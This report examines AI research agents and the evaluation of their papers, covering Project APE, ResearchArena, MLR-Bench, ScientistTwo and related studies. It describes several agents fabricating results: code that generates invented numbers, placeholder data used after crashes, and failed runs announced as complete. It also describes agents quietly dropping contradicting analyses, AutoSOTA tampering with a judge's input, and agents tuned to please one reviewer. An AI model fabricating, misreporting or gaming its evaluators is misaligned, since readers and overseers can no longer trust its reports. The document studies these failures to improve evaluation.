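David Yanagizawa-Drott of Zurich's Social Catalyst Lab launched the project in early 2026. Big Muddy Blog's *An end to end AI pipeline for policy evaluation papers* (2026) explains that most policies worldwide are never rigorously evaluated, so automating the work could be useful. According to Social Catalyst Lab's *Project APE*, Claude Opus 4.6 runs the process inside Claude Code, a coding agent. The model proposes a question, downloads public data, runs the analysis, and writes and revises the paper. If it can't get the data, it is supposed to switch to another question rather than invent data. Other companies' models rank the ideas, audit the code and review the drafts.

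Each finished paper enters the tournament. The judge isn't told which papers are AI-generated, and it reads every pair in both orders because language models can favour a paper because of its position in the prompt. In February the judge was Gemini 3 Flash. By April it was Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, a small Google model that the lab picked partly because a Claude model might favour papers written by Claude. Zampa (2026), in *Following the Crowd*, reports that the judge is instructed to reward novel questions, credible research designs (even if they find no effect) and openness about limitations, and to penalise weak designs and shallow analysis. Papers that fail an integrity check, such as a scan for fabricated data, receive extra losses.

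The lab also publishes its failures, so outsiders can see its whole output. *The Ideation Bottleneck* (Li, 2026) counted 912 AI papers and 43 published ones, including nine from the American Economic Review, in April 2026. The published papers won 82.9% of their matches against AI papers, so the AI papers won about 17%. In early March, the AI papers were winning between 4.7% and 7.6%, according to Personal Learnings' *Scott's Mixtape*, a reader's summary of economist Scott Cunningham's newsletter. The papers may have improved, but the change of judge could also explain some or all of the rise.

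### From matches to ratings

The project rates papers with TrueSkill, a system that Microsoft developed for ranking players. Each paper has an estimated strength, μ, and an uncertainty about that estimate, σ. The chance that paper A beats paper B is

Φ((μA − μB) / √(2β² + σA² + σB²))

where Φ is the normal distribution function and β represents how much a paper's performance varies from match to match. Suppose A leads by 5 points, both papers have σ = 1, and β is 4.17, its standard value. The denominator is about 6.06, so A's lead is worth 0.82 standard deviations and A has about an 80% chance of winning. With the same σ and β, a win rate of 82.9% corresponds to a lead of about 5.8 points.

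After each match, the winner's μ rises and the loser's falls. A paper's μ changes more if the result was surprising or the paper's rating was uncertain. Under the standard settings, a new paper starts at μ = 25 and σ = 8.33. It has a 31% chance of beating an established paper with μ = 30 and σ = 1. If it wins, its μ rises by about 7.7 points, while the established paper's falls by 0.1.

The tournament ranks papers by μ − 3σ, a cautious estimate that stops a paper from reaching the top after one lucky win. The new paper in this example now has a higher μ than the paper it beat (32.7 against 29.9) but still ranks far below it, with a score of about 15 compared with 27.

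Zampa collected the ratings on 13 April 2026. The average cautious score was 27.8 for 41 published papers and 12.3 for 981 AI papers. Part of this gap may reflect uncertainty, since a paper compared in few matches gets a lower score even if it is just as strong. The project also reports Elo ratings, the system used in chess, which averaged 1743 for the published papers and 1263 for the AI papers. Under the usual Elo formula, a paper rated 1743 would beat one rated 1263 about 94% of the time.

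Ratings in both systems are relative to the other papers in the tournament. If the lab added a thousand very weak papers, the existing ones could gain points by beating them without becoming any more publishable.

### Why the published papers win

Li tried to separate the quality of a paper's idea from that of its execution. To rate ideas, Li had a language model summarise each paper's question, approach and claimed contribution in 120 to 150 words. Two models, fine-tuned on past publication decisions with Gong and colleagues' method, then estimated the probability that the idea belonged in the top of four journal tiers. This probability averaged 47.1% for the published papers and 16.5% for the AI papers. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite rated execution from the full text, giving the published papers an average of 4.38 out of 5 and the AI papers 3.84.

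The gap was 2.23 standard deviations for ideas and 0.90 for execution. Li divides 2.23 by the sum of the two gaps and concludes that ideas account for about 71% of the difference in quality. This does not mean that ideas explain 71% of the AI papers' losses. A paper's tournament rank correlated more strongly with its execution score (0.40) than with its idea score (0.22), so execution seems to have influenced the judge's decisions more. Some of the difference between these correlations may arise because the model that judged the tournament also scored the execution.

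The idea scores are also questionable. One of the two models put 30 of the 41 published papers (73%) in the top tier, but Li's definitions reserve that tier for journals like the American Economic Review and place the AEJ journals one step lower. Only nine of the 41 papers appeared there, so the model rated at least 21 AEJ: Policy papers above their own journal's tier. It also put 22.9% of the AI papers in the top tier, a figure that is hard to trust given how high it rated the published ones. Li acknowledges that both models were trained mainly on management research, and Gong and colleagues found that such training transferred poorly to other fields.

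In the execution scores, AI papers did about as well as published ones on robustness checks, which test whether a result survives changes to the analysis. They did worst on explaining why a policy had its effect and whether the result would hold elsewhere. The main design in 74% of the AI papers was difference-in-differences, which compares the change over time in places affected by a policy with the change in places that were not. Only 24% of the published papers used it. Li suggests that relying on this method limits which questions the agents can study.

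Seven of the 912 AI papers (0.8%) beat the median published paper on both ideas and execution. If scores for ideas and execution were unrelated, about a quarter of the published papers would do so.

### Crowded and empty areas of research

Zampa tested whether agents write better papers on subjects that economists have already studied heavily. A language model turned each abstract into a list of numbers, with similar lists for abstracts on similar subjects. Zampa then measured how close each tournament paper was to the 100 most similar abstracts among roughly 1.7 million economics abstracts published since 2000.

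AI papers in more crowded areas did better. A one-standard-deviation increase in crowding was associated with a modest gain of 45 Elo points (95% confidence interval 7 to 83), enough to turn an even match into a 56% chance of winning. For published papers, the gain was 11 points (95% confidence interval −34 to 56).

Zampa's preferred explanation is that agents work better where their training data contain more examples to follow. The AI judge might also prefer familiar subjects, but Zampa argues that it would then favour them in published papers too. This comparison with published papers is weak because there are only 41 of them. The confidence interval for their effect includes the 45-point gain found for AI papers, so the effect could be the same for both. The difference between the two groups was statistically significant for TrueSkill scores but not for Elo ratings.

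### When human economists came last

Serafin Grundl (2026) found the opposite ranking in a different kind of contest. AI agents and human economists worked on the same causal inference tasks, which involved estimating the effect of one thing on another. According to Marginal Revolution's *A Comparison of Agentic AI Systems and Human Economists*, which quotes the paper, AI reviewers compared the code and write-ups in 300 groups, each with one human submission and one from each of three AI systems. GPT-5.4 ranked first on average, followed by GPT-5.3-Codex, Claude Opus 4.6 and the human economists.

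All three reviewers, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, produced this order. Two of them were judging their own model's work, but self-preference can't explain the result, because Opus ranked its own submissions third and Gemini had none. The reviewers could still have ranked the human-written papers last because of a preference that all AI reviewers share, such as one for the way language models write up an analysis.

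Grundl's result does not contradict Project APE's. In Grundl's study, the economists and the agents all answered a set question. In APE, both humans and agents had to choose a question worth answering, and the human papers had all passed review at selective journals. The median estimates of humans and agents in Grundl's study were similar, but the human estimates included more extreme values. If extreme estimates are more likely to be wrong, the agents may have been more dependable. However, an estimate close to the median can still be wrong.

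### Different estimates from the same data

A tournament judge sees only one version of each study, but another run of the same agent might have reached a different conclusion from the same data. Gao and Xiao (2026) examined how often this happens in *Nonstandard Errors in AI Agents*. They gave 150 Claude Code agents ten years of trading data on a large American stock fund and asked each to test the same six hypotheses.

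All 150 agents found that one standard trading cost, the gap between the best buying and selling prices, had fallen. They disagreed on whether daily trading volume had risen. The 90 agents that measured volume in dollars found growth of about 6% a year, and the 60 that counted shares found a decline of almost 5%. Both answers can be correct, since the price of a share can rise while fewer shares change hands. But if an agent's paper used only one measure, it would report a clear trend, and readers would not know that the other measure showed the opposite trend.

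The choice of model also affected the method. To measure market efficiency, 87% of the agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 used one family of statistics, and every agent running on Opus 4.6 used another. Hundreds of papers by one model may therefore make the same methodological choices, and agreement among them would be weaker evidence than agreement among independent researchers.

Written criticism from AI reviewers hardly changed the spread of estimates. Showing the agents the five highest-rated reports changed it much more. The spread shrank by 80% to 99% where agents settled on the same measure, but it grew on two of the six hypotheses. Many agents copied the method in the top reports, so their agreement does not make the estimates more accurate. Agents that learned from APE's winning papers might likewise converge on whatever its judge rates highly.

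Gao and Xiao had no human teams working on their data, but *AI “Errors”* (Huang, Menkveld and Yu, 2026) compares GPT-5.2 with 164 research teams that had already tested six hypotheses on 720 million trades in European stock futures. Huang, Menkveld and Yu ran GPT-5.2 repeatedly on the same task. Because the data were confidential, the model wrote its code from a description of them, and the code ran on a computer at the researchers' end.

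GPT-5.2's estimates varied less than the human teams', mainly because it kept making the same few choices. Unlike some human teams, it rarely removed outliers or the opening and closing minutes of trading. Such a narrow range of estimates can make AI research look more certain than it is. On the more complex hypotheses, GPT-5.2's estimates also differed systematically from the human ones, even when the comparison included only the best human work. Huang and colleagues call these differences "AI errors" but take no position on who was right.

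### Selective reporting

P-hacking means trying many analyses and reporting only the ones that give the result the researcher wants. One sign is an excess of results just past the usual threshold for statistical significance, where an estimate is 1.96 times its standard error. According to Personal Learnings, Cunningham looked for signs of p-hacking in 651 APE papers and reported finding some, but later retracted the claim because rounding had produced the pattern. For example, if a paper prints an estimate of 0.02 and a standard error of 0.01, their ratio is exactly 2, just past the threshold, although the unrounded ratio could be well below it.

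The retraction leaves no good evidence that APE's agents p-hack, but it doesn't show that they avoid it either. Cunningham's other experiment, in *Claude Code 45* (2026), suggests that agents can be pushed towards a result. Cunningham gave 300 agents the same data on employment and the minimum wage. Some also read a short summary of research finding that minimum wages reduce employment, some read a summary of research finding no effect, and the rest read neither.

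In the first half of the experiment, every agent had to use the same form of difference-in-differences, and the three groups produced similar estimates. In the second half, the agents could choose between three methods. Those that had read about job losses were about 24 percentage points more likely than the others to choose an older regression method, and on average they found larger job losses. Cunningham attributes the larger losses mainly to two choices that the older method allowed. The agents studied longer periods, which included increases in the federal minimum wage, and they used the size of each increase instead of just whether one had occurred.

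Each of these choices is defensible on its own, so a referee reading one paper would have little reason to object. But Personal Learnings reports that Cunningham found in the agents' logs that they had quietly abandoned analyses that contradicted the summary they had read. APE's agents choose their own questions and do not receive a summary slanted towards one answer, so they may be less prone to this. But they have the same freedom to choose methods, and a judge who sees only the finished paper cannot tell what they left out.

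### From a win to a publishable paper

An AI paper that beats a published one may not be publishable, because the judge makes mistakes. Suppose the judge picks the better paper 85% of the time, whether that is the AI paper or the published one. If every AI paper were worse than every published paper, the AI papers would still win 15% of their matches. Their actual win rate of 17% would then mean that the AI paper was better in only 3% of matches, and that the judge was right in about 15% of the matches AI papers won. If the judge is right 90% of the time, the AI paper was better in about 9% of matches, and about 47% of AI wins were correct. The lab could narrow this range by having economists judge a sample of the same pairs.

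The judge could also be biased in either direction. Zampa points out that its training data may have included the published papers. If it favours papers it recognises, the AI papers will look worse than they are. An AI judge might also overrate AI-written work, which would make the AI papers look better than they are. According to *Project APE* (2026), a catalogue entry on the project, no peer reviewer has assessed the APE papers, so the size of either bias is unknown.

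Both journals in the tournament are highly selective, so an AI paper can lose to nearly everything in them and still be good enough for a less prestigious journal. Cunningham argues that a more relevant test is whether AI papers could get past the editors of good field journals and reach referees.

In Li's data, the result depends heavily on the standard of comparison. While 0.8% of the AI papers beat the median published paper on both ideas and execution, 64% beat the lowest published score on each. The 64% is not an acceptance rate, because the two lowest scores may belong to different papers and a single underrated paper can make the lowest score very low.

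Zampa recommends adding a wider range of human work to the comparison, including unpublished and rejected papers. If the AI papers beat most rejected submissions to a field journal but lost to most accepted ones, they would probably be close to that journal's standard. The current tournament can show only that the judge usually considers the AI papers worse than papers from two of the most selective journals in economics.

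## Do well-scored AI papers hold up when their code and data are checked?

Project APE's judge, like most AI reviewers, is given only the finished paper, so it cannot check whether the numbers in a table came from a real experiment. Artifact-aware review checks the paper against its code, data and logs. In May 2026, a team at Cornell University used both kinds of review on the same 117 AI-written papers and reported the results in *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*

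The papers came from ResearchArena, a deliberately simple scaffold. Three coding agents (Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6, Codex with GPT-5.4 and Kimi Code with Kimi K2.5) each wrote three papers in each of 13 areas of computer science, such as compiler optimisation and computer vision. Each agent received the name of a field and short guidelines, then chose a question, ran experiments, and wrote and revised the paper. Each paper cost about $9 on average. An AI reviewer graded only the manuscripts, the three agents reviewed every paper with its artifacts, and the researchers inspected everything themselves.

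### Scores from the manuscript alone

The manuscript-only grades came from the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, a tool that lists a paper's strengths and weaknesses and gives an overall score calibrated to ICLR's scale of 0 to 10. For comparison, the team ran it on 200 human-written papers submitted to ICLR 2025 and 102 papers by FARS. The tool doesn't issue accept or reject decisions, so the team read each review and labelled its verdict as favourable or not.

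| Papers | Number | Average score | Standard deviation | Favourable verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICLR 2025, accepted | 100 | 5.59 | 0.59 | 76% |
| Claude Code | 39 | 5.45 | 0.70 | 41% |
| ICLR 2025, rejected | 100 | 5.34 | 0.75 | 52% |
| FARS | 102 | 5.06 | 0.62 | 22% |
| Codex | 39 | 4.93 | 0.85 | 13% |
| Kimi Code | 39 | 4.24 | 0.84 | 5% |

Claude Code's average score was between those of the rejected and accepted human papers, but this is weak evidence that its papers are competitive, because the score barely separates accepted papers from rejected ones. The difference between a random accepted paper and a random rejected one averages 0.25, with a standard deviation of √(0.59² + 0.75²), or 0.95. If scores follow a bell curve, the accepted paper would score higher only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. With 39 papers, Claude Code's average is also not statistically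 distinguishable from either human group's.

If 32% of submissions are accepted, the tool's average score for human papers works out to 5.42, close to the referees' 5.51. But the referees gave accepted papers an average of 6.54 and rejected ones 5.02, a gap six times as large as the tool's. Part of that gap exists because ICLR used the referees' scores to decide which papers to accept. If a second set of referees agreed with the first only as well as the two NeurIPS committees agreed with each other in 2021, the second set's gap would be about 0.9, still more than three times the tool's.

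The written verdicts are only slightly more informative. At the same 32% acceptance rate, a favourable verdict raises the chance that ICLR accepted a paper to 41%. Claude Code's papers had a higher average score than the rejected human papers but received fewer favourable verdicts. The difference in verdicts could be due to chance, but it means the score and the verdict can support opposite conclusions about the same papers.

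### When the reviewers could see the code

In the artifact-aware reviews, each of the three agents reviewed all 117 papers. The agents could read the files but not change them. They were told to compare every number in each paper's tables with the saved results, check that the logs showed real runs and that the code did what the paper described, and look up the references online.

Average scores fell from 5.45 to 4.60 for Claude Code, from 4.93 to 4.51 for Codex and from 4.24 to 3.38 for Kimi Code. Only one paper reached an average of 6, which the instructions defined as marginal and needing revision. One of Kimi Code's papers, on privacy in compressed models, scored 5.3 on its manuscript, but all three artifact-aware reviewers gave it a zero.

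Access to the artifacts may not explain the whole drop, because the reviewers and their instructions also changed. The new instructions required automatic rejection for false references or mismatched numbers. The choice of reviewer mattered even more, with average scores of 2.89 from Codex, 3.95 from Claude Code and 5.69 from Kimi Code. The Stanford tool had averaged 4.87 on the same papers, so if Kimi Code had been the only reviewer with the artifacts, access to them would have appeared to raise the scores. A cleaner test would give one reviewer the same instructions with and without the artifacts.

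The reviewers agreed more on how the agents ranked. All three, including Kimi Code itself, gave Kimi Code's papers the lowest average score. Claude Code and Codex each ranked their own papers first, and Kimi Code ranked Claude Code's first.

The two kinds of review also differed on which fields suited the agents. The Stanford tool, working from the manuscripts, scored Codex's papers higher in fields that need graphics processors, such as computer vision, than in other fields (5.16 against 4.55). The artifact-aware reviewers scored the two groups almost equally (4.50 and 4.53). The team suggests that agents can write more polished papers in the well-established fields that need graphics processors, but have more trouble running the experiments correctly.

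### What the researchers found

Two of the researchers inspected each paper together. They focused on integrity because anyone can check whether a number matches a results file, whereas novelty is more a matter of opinion.

| Share of papers with the problem | Claude Code | Codex | Kimi Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper does not match its artifacts | 31% | 5% | 77% |
| False references | 36% | 8% | 72% |
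| Underpowered experiments | 26% | 41% | 82% |
| Planned experiments not carried out | 18% | 21% | 33% |

A mismatch could be a number that differed from the saved output, or a method or setting that the paper described but the code did not contain. False references included real papers cited with the wrong details. The researchers called an experiment underpowered if, for example, it used one small dataset where the question needed several. These categories include carelessness as well as invention, so the rates do not measure deliberate fabrication alone.

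Codex was the most honest of the three but often attempted little. One of its papers tested a single image model on a single dataset, which is not enough to support a general conclusion. Kimi Code planned the most experiments, about 13 per paper, but averaged only 4.1 hours per project, compared with 6.8 for Codex and 13.0 for Claude Code. The code for one Kimi Code paper on adapting image models contained target results written in advance and added random variation to them to produce the reported measurements.

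Claude Code's problems were usually less blatant. Its paper on the order in which a compiler applies optimisations reported tests on 87 programs, but the artifacts supported only 20. The AI reviewers who had access to those artifacts still gave the paper an average of 5.33, and only one paper scored higher. AI reviewers may therefore miss a mismatch, or not treat it as serious, even when they have the artifacts.

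The researchers concluded that none of the 117 papers met the standard of a top venue. They judged this themselves, after reading the AI reviews and knowing that agents had written the papers. Many of the faults, however, are documented. More computing power did not seem to help. When Codex repeated its work in eight fields on faster processors, its average artifact-aware score fell from 4.50 to 4.26.

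### Invented results in 2025

Chen, Xiong and colleagues (2025) found even more fabrication in an earlier benchmark, *MLR-Bench*. They collected 201 research tasks based on machine-learning workshop themes and had Claude Code, running Claude 3.7 Sonnet, carry out experiments for ten of them. In eight, the reported results came from made-up or placeholder data.

In the logs, when a program crashed or a component was missing, the agent often generated plausible numbers instead of reporting the failure, even when instructed not to invent results. Human experts noticed some cases from the manuscripts alone, such as a score of 0.65 for random guessing that should have been close to 0.5. The AI judges found more because they could also read the code and logs.

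But the judges, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, often disagreed about how sound the work was. Chen and colleagues compared papers by The AI Scientist with papers by their own agent, MLR-Agent, which used Claude Code for its experiments. Out of 10 for soundness, Gemini gave The AI Scientist 5.0 and MLR-Agent 2.0, while Claude gave them 2.4 and 5.6. Claude may have favoured MLR-Agent because Claude Code ran its experiments. Averaging the two judges' scores hides this disagreement, because The AI Scientist gets 3.7 and MLR-Agent 3.8.

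Newer agents can still report success when they have failed. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite a 2026 test of complete scientific workflows in which ten models worked inside Claude Code. Of 849 failed runs, 641 ended with a message saying the work was complete.

### The 37-manuscript study

Gusev and Bernal Neira also cite *MLReplicate* (Gaddipati, Muhammed and colleagues, 2026), in which only ten of 37 agent-written manuscripts passed an automated review. Human reviewers then found invented or unsupported claims in some of those ten. *MLReplicate* reduced each of eight outstanding papers from ICML 2025 to a specification of its hypotheses, experiments and findings, and gave these to six research agents, including both versions of The AI Scientist. The agents ran on older models, mainly GPT-4o and o3-mini.

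Three of the 48 attempts produced nothing, and eight manuscripts were shorter than three pages. Three AI reviewers assessed each of the remaining 37 through the review system of a 2025 conference on AI scientists. Ten were accepted, which is 27% of the papers reviewed and 21% of all attempts. An agent called Agent Laboratory wrote five of the accepted papers, and the second version of The AI Scientist wrote none.

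Three experts then reviewed each accepted paper, knowing that an AI system had written it. Their average ratings ranged from borderline reject to reject. They reported invented or unsupported claims in 59% of reviews. The share of papers with such claims could be different, because each paper had three reviews and the experts could disagree. The AI and human overall ratings had a correlation of 0.29, but with ten papers the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.4 to 0.8.

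The experts judged the manuscripts without checking the underlying experiments, so they could catch only the problems visible in the text. Some invention was obvious, such as a results section that still contained the placeholder "[Dataset Name]". But the experts reported invention in only 33% of their reviews of papers by CycleResearcher, the lowest rate for any system, even though CycleResearcher runs no experiments that could have produced its results. A reader who sees only the manuscript can easily miss invented results if the prose is fluent and the numbers are plausible.

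### How deep a check needs to go

The easiest artifact check is to compare the numbers in the paper with the saved results. This catches copying errors and exaggerated claims, but Kimi Code's image-model paper would probably have passed, because the code had generated the results files from invented numbers. Someone had to read the code to find that problem. Rerunning the experiments is a stronger test of whether the code produces the reported results, but it can take as many resources as the original work.

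AI reviewers seem better at some of these checks than others. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite a 2026 test by Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott, in which automated verifiers caught nearly all the planted execution failures when they could read the logs, but fewer of the inconsistencies between paper and code. Gusev and Bernal Neira also cite a study in which agents reviewed 72 student projects and reliably found technical, code and data problems but missed problems of interpretation and context.

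Research can be poor even when the paper matches its artifacts perfectly. Codex's narrow studies mostly reported their results accurately. One of Claude Code's papers, on how data-cleaning steps affect each other, closely resembled an existing method called ShapleyPipe but did not cite or compare against it. A reviewer would need to know the literature to notice this, and the artifact-aware reviewers gave this paper 5.33 too.

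Some developers now build an artifact check into the research agent. In the system described in *The Agentic Scientist* (2026), the writing agent produces a map linking each claim to its source. In every round of revision, a separate audit agent reads a copy of the files and flags any number or conclusion that contradicts or goes beyond the data. This should reduce mismatches, but the audit cannot fix a badly designed experiment.

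### Human papers and newer models

None of these studies checked the code and data of human papers in the same way. ResearchArena compared its agents with ICLR authors only on scores based on the manuscript, so nobody knows how many accepted ICLR papers would also fail to match their code.

Human research has problems too. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite a 2018 study of 204 *Science* articles, in which researchers requested data and code from the authors and reproduced the findings of 26%. They also cite an agent that tried to repeat selected calculations from 111 published computational-physics papers and raised substantive concerns about roughly two-fifths of them. These figures are not directly comparable with Claude Code's 31% mismatch rate, since a result can be impossible to reproduce simply because the authors did not share their data. A fair comparison would mix accepted human papers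 that have public code with agents' papers, and have the same people inspect both without knowing who wrote them.

The agents in these studies are also well behind the strongest of December 2026. ResearchArena's models are the most recent, and the other two studies used older ones. Later results are mixed. Kirgis and colleagues found no misrepresentation in Claude Opus 4.8's two papers. GPT-6 Astra did best on the strict integrity checklist used by Lee and colleagues, but some of its papers still failed. The best agents therefore seem to fabricate less often than earlier ones, but still too often for a reader to trust their papers without checking the artifacts.

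## What happens when a research agent is tuned to satisfy its reviewer?

Some research agents revise their papers until an AI reviewer approves them, so the same score guides the revisions and measures the result. A score that reflects quality among ordinary papers can stop doing so once an agent revises its papers to raise it. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes less reliable when people use it as a target.

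Suppose a reviewer's score is a paper's quality plus the reviewer's liking for things unrelated to quality, such as a confident tone. If the two vary independently and by equal amounts among ordinary papers, a paper that scores one point higher than another is, on average, half a point better in quality. An agent revising for a higher score can raise either part. A new experiment may take a day, while rewriting the introduction takes seconds, so the agent might gain a point without improving the research.

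Random error can also raise the score. *Prompt-to-Paper* (2026) describes a bioinformatics agent that goes through 60 rounds of revision by default and generally keeps a new version only if its AI score improves. If repeated scores of an unchanged paper had a standard deviation of half a point, the best of 60 would be almost 1.2 points above the paper's average.

An in-loop reviewer guides the agent's work through its reviews or scores. A held-out reviewer scores the finished paper but plays no part in producing it. If the in-loop score rises and the held-out score doesn't, the agent may be learning to please one reviewer.

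### How ScientistTwo works

*ScientistTwo* (Nam, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) reports scores from both kinds of reviewer for a research agent that Google released in September 2026. The agent starts from a published paper and its code. The test used 107 machine-learning papers: 38 from NeurIPS 2025, five from ICLR 2026 and 64 from ICML 2026 that the conference had singled out as "spotlights".

The agent lists the limitations of the published method and proposes ways to overcome them. It tries each idea on part of the benchmark, then runs the promising ones on the full benchmark. After up to four rounds, it picks the best idea, runs ablations and drafts a paper.

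ScholarPeer, an AI reviewer that two of ScientistTwo's developers helped to build, then scores the draft from 1 to 10. If the score is below 8, the system plans and runs experiments to answer the criticisms and rewrites the paper, repeating this cycle at most twice. Finally, another agent acts as area chair and can send the underlying idea back for one more improvement. Claude Opus 4.8 does most of the coding and revises the drafts, and Gemini 3.6 Flash does most of the remaining work.

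ScientistTwo beat the published method on 86 of the 107 problems and wrote a paper on each. ScholarPeer accepted 79 of the 86 papers (91.9%). The Stanford Agentic Reviewer, which Nam and colleagues held out, accepted 62 (72.1%). If the 21 problems on which the agent failed are counted as rejections, the rates fall to 73.8% and 57.9%.

Nam and colleagues also had both reviewers score the human papers that supplied the problems.

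| Papers | Number | ScholarPeer (in-loop) | Stanford (held-out) |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2025, human originals | 38 | 6.2, accepts 65.8% | 5.5, accepts 76.3% |
| ScientistTwo on the same problems | 33 | 7.3, accepts 87.9% | 5.6, accepts 75.8% |
| ICML 2026 spotlights, human originals | 64 | 6.9, accepts 79.7% | 6.1, accepts 96.9% |
| ScientistTwo on the same problems | 49 | 7.6, accepts 93.9% | 5.7, accepts 69.4% |

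On the spotlight problems, the in-loop reviewer rated the AI papers above the human originals, while the held-out reviewer rated them below. Both differences are unlikely to be due to chance. On the NeurIPS problems, the held-out reviewer rated the two groups about equally, but the in-loop reviewer scored the AI papers more than a point higher. Revising papers to satisfy ScholarPeer therefore seems to have made its scores too favourable to ScientistTwo.

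### The first and second rounds of review

Nam and colleagues also scored the 49 papers on spotlight problems at each stage of the review loop.

| Rounds of review and revision | ScholarPeer score | ScholarPeer accepts | Stanford score | Stanford accepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.2 | 23 of 49 (46.9%) | 5.6 | 24 of 49 (49.0%) |
| One | 6.9 | 39 of 49 (79.6%) | 5.8 | 36 of 49 (73.5%) |
| Two | 7.6 | 46 of 49 (93.9%) | 5.7 | 34 of 49 (69.4%) |

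The first round of revision improved results with both reviewers. The held-out reviewer accepted 12 more papers, which is unlikely to be chance. The revision may have helped because ScientistTwo has to respond to criticism by running new experiments, whereas agents in the shadow evaluations mostly added caveats. The two AI reviewers may also both favor papers with more experiments, whether or not those experiments add much.

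In the second round, the in-loop reviewer, ScholarPeer, accepted seven more papers and the held-out reviewer accepted two fewer. These results are no good evidence that the round made the papers better or worse. They would fit an agent that had run out of real improvements and was now only pleasing ScholarPeer, but a drop of two papers is well within sampling noise. Even if only two verdicts changed, both would go the same way half the time by chance. If the two rounds are treated as separate samples, the 95% confidence interval for the change in held-out acceptance runs from a fall of 22 percentage points to a rise of 14. The held-out rate could therefore have risen as much as the in-loop rate, which rose by 14 points.

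The stopping rule may explain part of the in-loop rise. A paper that scores 8 leaves the loop, while the others get another review. If a reviewer gave each paper an 8 on 40% of readings, 40% of papers would pass on the first reading and 64% by the second, even without revision.

### ScientistTwo's other results

ScientistTwo's strongest evidence is its benchmark results, which don't depend on a reviewer's opinion. Its methods beat the published ones by 25.2% on average, but a few very large gains pull up this figure, and the median gain was 7.7%. The agent chose its best idea using the same benchmarks it then reported results on, which probably inflates the gains somewhat.

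The agent also rejected some easy improvements. On one problem involving medical signals recorded over time, a new method beat the published one on five of six measures. Ablations showed that the gain came from general training tricks instead of the new idea, so the agent did not count it as a success. Nam and colleagues contrast this with AutoSOTA, a rival system that edits published code to improve a chosen number. On one problem judged by a language model, AutoSOTA changed a line controlling the judge's input and left the model under study untouched. It reported an improvement, but its own re-evaluation gave 0.7557, slightly below the original 0.7586.

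An audit of 49 ScientistTwo papers found that the code reproduced every reported result and matched the method described, and that none of the 1,814 references was invented. The ResearchArena agents had a much worse record. However, ScientistTwo has separate agents that find and repair most of the faults the audit covers, so the audit is partly in-loop too. When Nam and colleagues switched those agents off, 11 of 50 papers described a method that did not match the code. The audit is still harder to satisfy with good prose than a reviewer is, because it checks facts such as whether a reference exists.

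The main evaluation relied on AI reviewers, but nine experienced human reviewers also assessed the 33 AI papers on NeurIPS problems, giving them 3.7 out of 5 for overall maturity and readiness for a top venue. They rated the AI papers equal overall to the accepted human papers, slightly behind on method and ahead on the range of experiments. The held-out reviewer had also found the two groups about equal, so the human ratings support its result over ScholarPeer's. The human reviewers did not assess the papers on spotlight problems, where the held-out reviewer found a clear gap.

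The human authors had to find a problem worth solving, while ScientistTwo was given working code and a problem that a leading conference had already approved. Equal ratings therefore do not mean that the agent matched everything the authors achieved.

### Revising rejected human papers

Vats and colleagues ran a similar test with AppliedScientist, which revises existing papers. They gave it 30 human-written ICLR papers, of which 25 had been rejected and five were borderline acceptances. In each of five rounds, it could change the code, run experiments and rewrite the text, but had to keep the central idea.

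From the original to the best revision, the in-loop score rose by an average of 1.16 points, from 5.37 to 6.53. The held-out Stanford score rose by 0.65, from 5.50 to 6.15. Vats and colleagues conclude that the papers really improved. The held-out gain supports this, but choosing the best of five versions also favors scores that are high by chance. In the ten papers whose in-loop scores they list round by round, the average gain was 1.3 points at the best version but only 0.5 at the last one.

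They also report that papers improved more when the agent received feedback from an AI reviewer than when it criticised its own work using a fixed prompt. This result is based only on the in-loop reviewer's scores, because the Stanford tool did not score the self-revised papers.

AppliedScientist fixed 128 of 150 weaknesses in execution, such as missing comparisons, but only two of 18 weaknesses in the idea itself. The AI reviewer kept raising its objections about novelty across rounds of revision. Vats and colleagues found that all 23 earlier papers the AI reviewer cited in support existed and were relevant. A reviewer that gives feedback during revision can therefore keep objecting to a weakness that the agent hasn't addressed.

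### Training on a reviewer's score

Training a model on a reviewer's scores has a wider effect than revising one paper for that reviewer, because it changes how the model writes every later paper. The survey *Can AI Be a Good Peer Reviewer?* (2026) describes this arrangement as a closed loop of research, review and refinement.

*CycleResearcher* (2024) describes an early example, in which one model writes papers and another, CycleReviewer, scores them. Training uses pairs of papers with different scores and makes the writer more likely to produce papers like the higher-scoring one. After several cycles, the writer's papers scored close to human preprints in simulated reviews.

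Other reviewers gave CycleResearcher's papers much lower scores. When Nam and colleagues tested six of them, ScholarPeer's scores averaged 1.0 and the Stanford tool's averaged 2.8, and neither accepted any. CycleResearcher may have learned to write papers that CycleReviewer in particular scores highly, but six papers is a small sample and the other reviewers may be stricter. CycleResearcher also ran no experiments, so its reward could not depend on whether the results were real.

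*PaperGym* (2026) trains a model to write research plans that satisfy a grader. The grader is a frozen copy of the original model, which checks each plan against a list of criteria using a reference answer. The reward is the share of criteria met. Separate criteria make the grading more specific than a single overall score. But the grader has the same weaknesses the writer had at the start of training, and because it is frozen, it can't adapt to new ways of gaming the criteria.

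An example from *ACTG-ARL* (2025) shows how a checklist can fail. Researchers trained a model to write scientific abstracts with specified features, such as the organism studied and the sample size. One output scored 8 out of 8 by mentioning every feature in a single short sentence, although it would not pass as a proper abstract.

### Do AI reviewers favour AI-written text?

If AI reviewers prefer the way AI models write, a research agent has an advantage even without tuning. In *LLM-REVal*, Li, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared 100 human ICLR papers with AI-written papers on the same topics. An AI reviewer running on DeepSeek-R1 accepted 78% of the AI papers and 49% of the human ones. Three other reviewing models showed the same pattern.

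In the 15 pairs where the AI reviewer favoured the AI paper by the widest margin, human annotators preferred the human paper in 56.7% of judgements and the AI paper in 33.3%. The AI reviewer was most likely to be wrong on these pairs, so the result may overstate how often it disagrees with human annotators overall.

To save time, the agent also predicted its experimental results instead of running the experiments. Predicted results can look as good as the writer likes, so the AI papers' higher scores may reflect attractive results as well as a familiar style. In a separate test that better isolates the effect of style, a language model polished 40% of the text of human papers while keeping the content, and their average score rose from 5.69 to 5.94.

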